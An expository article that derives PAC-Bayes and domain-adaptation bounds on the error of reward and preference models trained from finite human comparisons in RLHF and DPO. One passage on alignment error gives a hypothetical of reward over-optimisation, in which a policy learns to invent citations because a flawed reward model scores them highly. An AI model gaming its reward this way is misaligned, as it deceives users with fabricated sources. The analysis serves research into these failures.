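# PAC-Bayes and domain-adaptation bounds on the error of preference models learned from finite feedback

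## Learned preference models and the errors left by finite feedback

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two responses to a prompt a person would prefer. Developers of language models use it because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick one. The developers fit the model to a limited number of choices made by annotators. They then use it to judge or steer a much larger number of outputs that no annotator has compared, and some of those judgments will be wrong.

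Two families of results in statistical learning theory limit how wrong a preference model learned from finite feedback can be. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") limit how far a model's error on new comparisons can exceed its error on the comparisons used to train it. Domain-adaptation bounds limit how much the error can grow when the prompts, annotators or responses change. Both are inequalities that hold under stated assumptions, so a reader needs to know where the comparisons come from, how training uses them, and which of several errors the inequality covers.

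### From one comparison to a trained policy

A language model writes two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains the scattering of sunlight in three plain sentences. Response B is longer, sounds more confident, and gets the physics wrong. An annotator picks A, which adds a record to the dataset containing the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. Another annotator might have picked B. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such labels as judgments, made under instructions and time pressure, on which reasonable people can disagree and which may favor a confident answer over a correct one.

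Developers usually fit a reward model to these records. A reward model is a preference model that gives each response a single score, $r(x,y)$, and compares responses by their scores. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and equates the log-odds of preferring one response with the difference of the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

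If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person picks A is 0.73. Training adjusts the model to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, averaged over all records. The record above contributes a loss of 0.31. Had the annotator picked B, the same scores would have cost 1.31, and training would have pushed the score of B up and that of A down. (Some patterns of preference fit no set of scores at all, a problem that more data does not cure.)

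The reward model then serves as the target for a second round of training. The language model that produces the responses, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, learns to produce responses with high scores. An unrestrained policy would wander into text unlike anything the annotators saw, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

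$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of movement, and KL is a measure of distance defined below. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings, and optimised a version of GPT-3 against it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process, but he still calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective".

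*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of the score. The trained policy therefore defines an implicit score for every response, so it is also a preference model.

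### Risk, sampling and divergence

Suppose a developer trains a preference model on 10,000 comparisons and it predicts 2,400 of them wrongly. Its empirical risk, the average loss on the collected data, is 24% if the loss is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one. The population risk is the expected loss on a new comparison from the same distribution, with the same source of prompts, response generator and pool of annotators. Nobody can observe the population risk exactly, but if it is 29%, the generalisation gap (population risk minus empirical risk) is 5 percentage points. The gap tends to be positive because training fits the parameters to those 10,000 comparisons, including accidental patterns such as one busy annotator's fondness for bulleted lists.

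Training uses the smoother Bradley-Terry loss, and a low value implies a low error rate. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates, for the preference setting, a standard result that accuracy falls short of the best attainable by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, and an excess of 0.005 allows up to 10.

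The best attainable accuracy is well below 100% because people disagree. If 80% of annotators would pick A, a model that always predicts A is wrong about one annotator in five. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two people's choices on a pair are independent draws from the same split of opinion, the highest accuracy any model could reach is between 73% and 84%. Their reward models predicted the training labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, so the avoidable error was between almost zero and 11 percentage points. For labellers whose choices they had kept out of training, accuracy was 69.6%. This small drop reflects a change of distribution, which the definition of population risk does not cover.

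Most bounds assume that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comparison comes from the same distribution and none gives information about the errors in another. Preference data often violate this assumption. Nine ranked responses yield 36 comparisons, but if an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds no information. Counted this way, InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but at most 33,000 independent units, and fewer if one customer wrote many of the prompts. A bound that treats a million such pairs as independent observations will look much tighter than the evidence allows. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate records, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they switched to treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single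 training example.

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i Q(i)\,\log\frac{Q(i)}{P(i)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If 80% of annotators pick A over B, a model that predicts an even split has a divergence of 0.19 nats from the annotators, compared with only 0.013 nats for a model that predicts 73% for A. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to minimising this divergence between the labels and the predictions. The same formula measures how far a policy has moved from its reference, as in the RLHF penalty, and, in PAC-Bayes theory, how far training has moved a distribution over models from the one fixed in advance. Because these divergences compare different objects, a small value of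 one does not imply a small value of another.

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what one knows without data. Random guessing gets half of all two-way comparisons wrong, so a theorem that limits a preference model's error to 63% can be valid but useless. The threshold depends on the task. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model can find the one correct response among four. Guessing fails 75% of the time on that task, so a limit of 63% would carry some information.

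### Three quantities called alignment error

Broadly, alignment error is the gap between what a learned model or policy does and what the people giving feedback want. Researchers use this term, or similar ones, for at least three measurable quantities.

Preference error is the rate of wrong predictions on new comparisons like those in the training data. It is the population risk from the last section, measured on pairs of responses from whatever policy generated that data.

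Reward error is the score's error on responses that the trained policy produces. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write it as the difference between the learned score $\hat r(x,y)$ and a target score $r^*(x,y)$ that represents what people want. They average that difference separately over the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data and the distribution that the current policy induces. The second average is the relevant one once the policy has changed.

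Policy shortfall is how much lower the trained policy's average target score is than that of the best available policy. It is the quantity users experience and the hardest to measure, because the target score is a theoretical construct and people may not agree on one.

A small preference error can coexist with a large reward error. Suppose that 1% of the responses in the training comparisons contain an invented citation. People would value these responses at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they value the others at close to 0.5. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives 0.9 to every response with an invented citation. If the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, just under 2% of pairs contain one response with an invented citation and one without. The reward model gets those pairs wrong and nearly all others right, so its preference error is about 2%, and its average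 overestimate across the original responses is 0.008. If a policy trained against this reward learns to invent citations in 90% of its responses, the average overestimate rises to 0.72. The reward model is unchanged and would still be 98% accurate on new comparisons of the original kind. But the average value of the responses to people has dropped from 0.50 to 0.14, a shortfall of at least 0.36.

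The KL penalty discourages this. Raising the probability of a class of responses from 1% to 90% adds at least 3.8 nats of KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.05$, though, the penalty is about 0.19, while the predicted score rises from 0.50 to 0.86, so the shift still increases the policy's objective. How far real policies shift in this way, which the literature calls reward over-optimisation, is an empirical question.

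The example put scores on a fixed scale, but comparisons alone do not determine one. Adding 100 to the score of every response to the sky question gives A 101.2 and B 100.2. The difference is still 1, so every Bradley-Terry probability is unchanged. The added amount can differ between prompts, so comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt and cannot establish whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant does not change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective either. DPO depends on this freedom because its implicit score equals the reward minus a term that involves only the prompt, and that term cancels in every comparison.

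The missing constant complicates the measurement of reward error. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt 100 too high, its error by the plain formula is enormous, but the shift does no harm. Developers therefore fix the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, rescaled scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Any bound on reward error must either adopt a convention like these or bound differences between scores. Tang and colleagues assume target scores between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that pairwise labels usually don't reveal the squared error against that target.

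Policy shortfall also does not follow mechanically from the other two errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy badly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The lower bound on the time the policy needs for a given improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power of minus one third, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises the bound tenfold. Errors can also be harmless or even helpful. For simplified policies, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score for a response the policy hardly ever produces has a negligible effect on training, and that too low a score for a mediocre response can speed training up by keeping the policy from settling on it.

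Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy predicts results only loosely, and how loosely depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, then had each pick the best of 16 responses to a range of test questions. Benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The relation mostly disappeared when they trained policies against 17 reward models. Models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and several top-scoring ones failed to improve the policy because they derived from a different base model. The experiments in *R-Align* (2026), on reward models that write out a rationale before judging, gave a correlation of only 0.366 between label accuracy and performance after RLHF. However, those reward models all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, a range narrow enough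 to weaken almost any correlation. Much of the contrast between picking responses and training policies probably arises because training changes the kind of responses the reward model must score, while picking among existing responses keeps it close to the data it was trained on.

Researchers differ on what bounds are useful for in this setting. Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and their collaborators, who work on compressing language models, treat them as guarantees. If a large model can be described in few enough bits, they can certify that its error is lower than that of guessing. Tang and colleagues use bounds to identify where error comes from. Their bound splits the error of an RLHF policy into parts due to sampling, the shift in the reward model's inputs and the handling of the KL penalty. They use it to advise on how to divide a budget between prompts and sampled responses, and where to collect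 new preference labels. Wills and colleagues supply the main argument for a third, more sceptical view, that such bounds don't capture the largest errors. They argue that when no set of scores fits the preferences, part of the error remains regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model, and that even perfect preference accuracy would not establish that the policy's responses had improved.

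## How a PAC-Bayes bound is built and what it assumes about preference data

Suppose a developer trains a preference model on 60,000 comparisons and it predicts 25% of them wrongly. The developer wants an upper limit on the model's error on new comparisons, and accepts a 5% chance that the limit is wrong. The training error tends to understate the error on new comparisons, so a PAC-Bayes bound adds an allowance to it. The allowance grows with the KL divergence between two distributions over models: the prior, which the developer fixes before seeing the data, and the posterior, which the developer chooses afterwards. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) derives such bounds in a few steps, and each assumption about the data is needed at a particular step.

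### Concentration for one fixed model

Write $h$ for a preference model, $m$ for the number of comparisons, $\hat R(h)$ for the empirical risk and $R(h)$ for the population risk, with a loss between 0 and 1. If the developer had fixed $h$ before collecting any comparisons, $\hat R(h)$ would be an average of $m$ independent numbers with expected value $R(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. For any $\lambda > 0$,

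$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{\lambda (R(h)-\hat R(h))}\Big] \le e^{\lambda^2/8m},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ averages over all the datasets the developer might have collected. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. Combining the two and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

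With 60,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is half a percentage point.

The trained model was not fixed in advance, though. If the developer picks the best of $M$ candidates, any one of them might have done well by luck, and the chances of a misleading result add up. The union bound accounts for this by replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$. A million candidates raise the allowance only to 1.2 points, because the logarithm grows slowly. But a reward model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters is one of $2^{64\text{ billion}}$ candidates, which raises the allowance to about 600. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative.

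### Change of measure

The union bound treats all candidate models equally, whereas PAC-Bayes theory starts from a prior $P$ that assigns more probability to some models than to others. The prior could be, for example, a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights. The posterior $Q$ can be any distribution, and developers usually centre it on the trained weights.

Averaging Hoeffding's inequality over models drawn from $P$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Because $P$ does not depend on the data, one can swap the order of the two averages and apply Markov's inequality once, to the whole prior. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

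$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\Big[e^{\lambda(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\Big] \le \frac{e^{\lambda^2/8m}}{\delta}.$$

So far this concerns models drawn from the prior, most of which predict badly. The change-of-measure inequality, due in its general form to Donsker and Varadhan, carries it over to the posterior. For any bounded function $\varphi$ of the model and for all posteriors at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

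A small example shows why KL divergence is the right penalty. Suppose the average of $e^{\varphi}$ under the prior is at most 1. Then the models in a group with prior probability 1/1,000 cannot all have $\varphi$ above about 6.9, since $e^{6.9}/1{,}000$ is about 1. A posterior confined to that group has a KL divergence from the prior of at least $\ln 1{,}000$, which is also about 6.9.

Setting $\varphi = \lambda(R-\hat R)$, and writing $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for the average risks of models drawn from $Q$, gives a bound due to Olivier Catoni:

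$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \frac{\lambda}{8m} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

### McAllester, Seeger-Maurer and Catoni

The best $\lambda$ in Catoni's bound depends on the KL divergence, which the developer learns only after training, while the proof requires a $\lambda$ chosen beforehand. Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer avoided $\lambda$ by a different choice of $\varphi$. They used $m$ times the divergence between two biased coins,

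$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

with $q=\hat R(h)$ and $p=R(h)$. The average of $e^{\varphi}$ is then at most $2\sqrt m$, and the same steps lead to

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}.$$

A computer finds the largest $R(Q)$ that satisfies this. For a formula that one can solve by hand, the inequality $2(q-p)^2 \le \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ gives the best-known version, named after David McAllester:

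$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

McAllester's own theorem, as Alquier states it, has a larger additive term, $\ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac52 \ln m + 8$. With 60,000 comparisons, this term is 38.5 nats instead of 9.2, but the difference matters little when the KL divergence is hundreds or thousands of nats.

The Seeger-Maurer form improves most on McAllester's when the training error is near zero. If its right-hand side equals 0.02, a model with no training errors gets an error limit of 2% from the Seeger-Maurer form and 10% from McAllester's. At a training error of 25%, the limits are 34.2% and 35%. Annotators disagree too often for a preference model to reach a training error near zero without memorising labels, so the Seeger-Maurer form improves little on McAllester's for preference data.

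Catoni's bound is useful for choosing the posterior. It is linear in both the training error and the KL divergence, so it has an exact minimiser, the Gibbs posterior, which weights each model by $P(h)\,e^{-\lambda \hat R(h)}$. A developer who wants to tune $\lambda$ can list some values in advance and apply a union bound over the list, which adds the logarithm of its length. Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), uses this device with an infinite list by giving each value its own share of $\delta$. The monograph also has a curved version of the bound:

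$$R(Q) \le \frac{1-\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\lambda}{m}\hat R(Q) - \tfrac{1}{m}[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\tfrac1\delta]\big)}{1-e^{-\lambda/m}}.$$

With the best $\lambda$, this bound matches the Seeger-Maurer form without the $\ln(2\sqrt m)$ term. Omitting that term reduces the complexity term's numerator by 6.2 nats at 60,000 comparisons, before adding the penalty for choosing $\lambda$.

### KL as a number of bytes

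If the prior $P$ covers a countable list of models and the posterior puts all its weight on one model $h$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$. Any scheme for writing models as files supplies such a prior. A model whose file is $C(h)$ bits long gets probability $2^{-C(h)}$, and these probabilities add up to at most 1 as long as no complete file is the beginning of another. The KL divergence is then the file length in nats, $C(h)\ln 2$, so a model that compresses well gets a tighter bound.

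The decoder may use anything the developer fixed before seeing the comparisons, including the architecture, the random seed and the pretrained weights, so the code needs to describe only the changes that training made. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses this compression form and adds $2\ln C(h)$ to cover codes whose files do not mark their own end.

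In the example of 60,000 comparisons and 25% training error, a guarantee of at most 35% error leaves a gap of 10 points. McAllester's form then requires

$$\mathrm{KL} \le 2 \times 60{,}000 \times 0.10^2 - \ln\frac{2\sqrt{60{,}000}}{0.05} \approx 1{,}200 - 9 \approx 1{,}190 \text{ nats},$$

or about 215 bytes. A guarantee that merely beats chance leaves a gap of 25 points and allows about 7,490 nats, or 1.35 kilobytes. The Seeger-Maurer form raises the two budgets to about 250 bytes and 1.41 kilobytes.

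At 16 bits per parameter, 215 bytes hold 107 parameters. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a learned product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters from applying LoRA to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which still leaves about 17.5 million parameters, or 35 megabytes. Even the smallest LoRA update to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters and takes up 16 kilobytes, twelve times the budget for beating chance. A full reward model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes, about 37 million times the 215-byte budget for a 35% guarantee.

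More data would help only slowly. For a 10-point gap, the description can use only 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits, per comparison, so a developer who stored the 35-megabyte adapter without compression would need nearly 10 billion comparisons. But file size is only an upper limit on description length. Whether the bounds can be useful for large models depends on how far compression can shrink the update while keeping the training error low.

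A bound must also account for everything learned in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, offer a PAC-Bayes theorem for a reward model that infers hidden variables for each comparison, representing the importance of different objectives and the features of each response. The theorem's KL term sums how far these variables lie from their priors, but it omits the trained network weights that compute them, which are the main place where such a model can overfit. The sum also grows with the dataset. If it averages 0.5 nats per comparison, the gap the bound permits stays at about 50 points however many comparisons there are. Liu and colleagues do not compute a value for the bound. Their experiments support the method better than the theorem does, and they report a rise in accuracy from 88.98% to 92.36% on a cleaned set of preference data.

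### The first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks

Until 2017, nobody had computed a non-vacuous bound for a neural network with many more parameters than training examples. Langford and Caruana had applied PAC-Bayes bounds to networks with two hidden units in 2001. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters. They used 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and reduced the task to distinguishing the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

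They first trained six networks in the ordinary way until the training error was almost zero. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution centred on its trained value and adjusted the centres and widths to minimise the bound itself. A wider distribution adds fewer nats to the divergence from the prior, because it specifies the weight less exactly, but it makes the network noisier. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random weights from which training had started. They chose its variance from a preset list and added a union-bound term to account for the choice.

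The noise raised the training error to just under 3%. The KL divergences ranged from 5,144 to 8,558 nats, which gave upper bounds on the error of between 16.1% and 22.3%. The noisy networks' error on separate test images was about 3%, so the bounds were loose by a factor of five or more, though still far below the 50% error of random guessing. As a control, Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, which no network can predict better than chance on new images. The network fit the training labels almost perfectly, but the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was, correctly, vacuous.

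The smallest KL divergence, 5,144 nats, is equivalent to 928 bytes, about 2,000 times less than the 1.9 megabytes that the network's 471,000 parameters would take up at 32 bits each. McAllester's form of the bound would have given the same network a limit of about 24.5% instead of 16.1%.

These figures do not carry over directly to preference models. With 60,000 comparisons and a training error of 25%, the same KL divergence of 5,144 nats would guarantee only that the true error is below about 45%, even in the Seeger-Maurer form. Noisy labels raise the training error and also widen the gap between it and the bound for a given KL divergence.

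### Comparisons that are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent records, but pairs taken from one ranking are not independent. Suppose the 60,000 comparisons came from 10,000 prompts, each with four responses ranked by one annotator, giving six pairs per prompt.

The safe fix is to count prompts rather than pairs. The average error over a prompt's six pairs lies between 0 and 1, and these averages are independent if the developer drew the prompts independently. The proof then holds with $m = 10{,}000$. The budget for a 35% guarantee falls from 215 bytes to 35 bytes, and the budget for beating chance falls from 1.35 kilobytes to 224 bytes.

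This count is too low when errors within a prompt are only weakly correlated. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors on two pairs from the same prompt, the average error varies as much as it would with $60{,}000/(1+5\rho)$ independent comparisons. A correlation of 0.2 gives an effective $m$ of 30,000, and only a correlation of 1 reduces it to 10,000. However, the standard bounds cannot take advantage of a small $\rho$. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) gives a general method for dependent records, including the pairs that arise in ranking, which sorts them into groups of mutually independent records. Here that takes six groups, each with one pair per prompt, so the effective $m$ is again 10,000. The paper acknowledges that its framework ignores how strong the dependence is.

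The bound that Tang and colleagues derive for RLHF policies also contains one sampling term that depends only on the number of prompts and another that shrinks as either the number of prompts or the number of responses per prompt grows. With the prompts fixed, going from one response per prompt to infinitely many reduces the sum of these two terms by at most half.

Repeated annotators raise a harder problem, because the right count depends on whom the guarantee is meant to cover. If the developer assigns each comparison at random to one of 40 annotators, the comparisons can be independent draws, and the guarantee applies to the judgments of those 40 people. If the guarantee must cover new annotators from the same population, the independent unit is the annotator and $m$ is 40. McAllester's form then allows a gap of 26 points even when the KL divergence is zero, so with a 25% training error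 the bound is at least 51%, which is vacuous for any model. The developer can fix this by recruiting more annotators and having each label fewer comparisons.

Lotfi and colleagues faced a similar choice with text, where neighbouring words are correlated. Their main bounds treat a whole document as one record. They also consider shorter sequences sampled at random from a fixed collection, but that kind of guarantee applies only to the collection, not to the process that produced it.

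Many developers collect comparisons in rounds, using a newer policy to generate the responses each time. Hoeffding's inequality can still apply when records come from different distributions, but it then bounds the average error over all rounds, which may be lower than the error on the latest round. The rounds are also dependent, because labels from earlier rounds were used to train the policy that generated later responses.

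### A prior that has seen the data

The step that swaps the two averages fails if the prior depends on the comparisons. For example, a lookup table could store all 60,000 labels and guess on everything else. If the developer could choose a prior concentrated on that table, the KL divergence would be zero and the formula would give an error bound below 1%, but the true error on new comparisons would be 50%.

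A milder version of this can easily happen with reward models. The natural prior centres on the pretrained weights, because fine-tuning usually moves them only a little. But the pretraining data may have included public preference datasets from the web. Those weights could then already contain information about the labels, and the KL term would not account for it. Outsiders can't easily determine how large this effect is, because developers rarely publish their full pretraining data.

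The cleanest fix is to collect the comparisons after freezing the pretrained model. That model can still write the responses, because the comparisons are fresh draws from a distribution fixed before collection. Choosing among several pretrained models by their results on the comparisons does use the data, but a union bound accounts for this by adding only about 3 nats for 20 candidates.

Developers who cannot collect new data can split what they have. They train on 30,000 comparisons, centre the prior on the result, continue training on all 60,000, and compute the bound from the second 30,000 alone. Alquier calls such data-dependent priors a very important way to tighten bounds for deep networks. The KL divergence allowed for a 10-point gap falls to about 107 bytes, but those bytes only have to describe what the second half of the data changed. If the developer stops training after the first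 half, the KL divergence is zero and this amounts to a held-out test.

### Losses without an upper limit

The error rate meets the requirement that the loss lie between 0 and 1, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no upper limit. When a model scores the rejected response 50 points above the preferred one, the loss is about 50. A few such comparisons could dominate the population risk without appearing in the training data.

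The simplest repair is to state the guarantee for the error rate and use the Bradley-Terry loss only for training. The guarantee then covers which response the model picks, but not how confident it is. To cover confidence as well, the developer can clip score differences to between $-B$ and $B$. This confines the loss to an interval of length exactly $B$ and multiplies the permitted gap by $B$. Suppose the average training loss is 0.5 and $B$ is 5. Predicting an even split on every comparison gives a loss of 0.69, so a bound that beats this can allow a gap of only 0.19. That leaves a budget of about 170 nats, or 31 bytes, compared with 1.35 kilobytes for beating chance on the error rate.

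Lotfi and colleagues keep the loss bounded for language models by mixing each prediction with a uniform guess. In a two-way comparison, a 10% share of guessing keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the loss varies by at most about 2.9. With clipped scores or smoothed predictions, the guarantee applies only to the altered model. Tang and colleagues clip the log-ratio between the policy and its reference for the same reason, but their bound still covers the objective with the exact log-ratio because it adds a term for the average amount that clipping removes. That term does not shrink as the data grow.

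### One deployed model instead of a random draw

$R(Q)$ is the average error of a predictor that draws a new model from the posterior for every comparison. Developers normally deploy a single model, and its error can be higher than $R(Q)$ even when $R(Q)$ is low.

One repair is for the developer to draw a single model from the posterior and keep it. Alquier proves a version of Catoni's bound for this case. It replaces the KL divergence with $\ln\big(Q(h)/P(h)\big)$ for the drawn model $h$; the KL divergence is the average of this quantity over draws from $Q$. The 5% chance of failure then covers the randomness in both the data and the draw. But the guarantee applies to the noisy draw, not to the clean weights at the centre of the posterior, and the noise can reduce accuracy. In one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks, it raised the test error from 1.8% to 3.4%.

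Another option is to average the clipped score differences of many models drawn from $Q$. Because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score difference, the resulting predictor has a loss no higher than the models' average loss. The error rate is not convex, and the guarantee for a majority vote is weaker. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the models are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the models' average. If the average is guaranteed to be at most 35%, this only limits the vote's error rate to 70%, which is too weak to be useful.

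The compression form avoids the problem because its posterior puts all its weight on one model. The developer must then deploy the model exactly as the compressed file reproduces it, even if compression made it less accurate, and can no longer use a broad posterior to reduce the KL divergence.

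## How domain-adaptation bounds carry error from one distribution to another

PAC-Bayes bounds cover only new comparisons from the source distribution, which supplied the labelled data. Developers also need to know the error on the target distribution, where they will use the model. Domain-adaptation bounds start from the source error and add terms for how the target differs from the source. A developer can estimate some of these terms from unlabelled prompts and responses, but the term for a change in what people prefer usually requires labels from the target.

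### What can change between source and target

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function. Either can change from one domain to another. In preference data, an input is a prompt with two responses, and the labelling function gives the share of annotators who would pick the first response.

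Suppose a developer trains a model on comparisons about cooking and homework, then uses it on medical questions. This is covariate shift if the inputs change but the share of people who would pick one given response over another does not. New annotators cause a different kind of shift, because they may label the same pairs differently. For example, Ouyang and colleagues measured a drop of about 3 points on labellers kept out of training.

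A newer policy changes the responses but not people's preferences, so it too causes covariate shift. But in this case the preference model helped create its own target distribution. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, study a similar situation, where people react to a classifier. For example, a loan applicant might use savings to pay down debt because the lender's model penalises debt more than it rewards savings. They show that the bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds when the target is the distribution induced by these reactions. For a preference model, the developer could evaluate that bound only after training the policy, and each further round of training would create a new target.

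Whether a change counts as a change in inputs depends on what the record contains. If a developer rewrites the annotation guidelines and the record omits them, identical inputs get different labels, and preferences appear to have changed. Moving to another language usually changes the prompts, responses and annotators at once.

### The triangle inequality and λ

Let $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ be the error rates of a model $h$ on the source and the target, and let $R_S(h,h')$ and $R_T(h,h')$ be the rates at which models $h$ and $h'$ disagree on each. Let $h^*$ be the model in the class $\mathcal H$ with the lowest total error on both domains, $\lambda = R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$. The derivation has three steps.

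If $h$ gets a target comparison wrong, then either $h^*$ also gets it wrong or the two models disagree. Hence

$$R_T(h) \le R_T(h^*) + R_T(h,h^*).$$

The developer cannot observe $h^*$, but can limit how much any two models' disagreement rate changes between the domains. Half the divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is defined as the largest such change:

$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|R_S(h,h') - R_T(h,h')\big|.$$

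So $R_T(h,h^*)$ is at most $R_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. Finally, two models can disagree on a source comparison only if one of them is wrong, which gives $R_S(h,h^*) \le R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Adding up,

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda.$$

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that uses the total variation distance, which covers every possible set of inputs. Nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also too strict, because two policies that never write exactly the same text are as far apart as possible by this measure, even if their texts differ only in punctuation. The divergence above counts only differences that could make two models in the class disagree.

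The last term, λ, accounts for changes in annotators' preferences. Suppose the old annotators always picked the longer response and the new ones always pick the shorter. If the prompts and responses stay the same, the divergence is zero. A model that has learned the old rule has 0% error on the source domain and 100% on the target. Any model's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%, so λ is 1, and the bound correctly allows a target error of 100%.

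Unlabelled target data cannot reveal this problem, because the pairs look the same as before. Estimating $R_T(h^*)$ requires preference labels from the target population. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments on the sentiment of product reviews, they treat λ as negligible. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, because most words used to praise a book are also used to praise a blender, but it is riskier for preferences about length, tone or directness, on which groups of people may differ.

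### Label noise and the discrepancy distance

Disagreement among annotators makes this bound much weaker for preference models than for tasks with clean labels. Suppose annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair in both domains. The best model then has 20% error in each domain, so λ, the sum of these errors, is 40%. Even if the source and target are identical, a model with 25% source error has a target error bound of 65%, which is vacuous.

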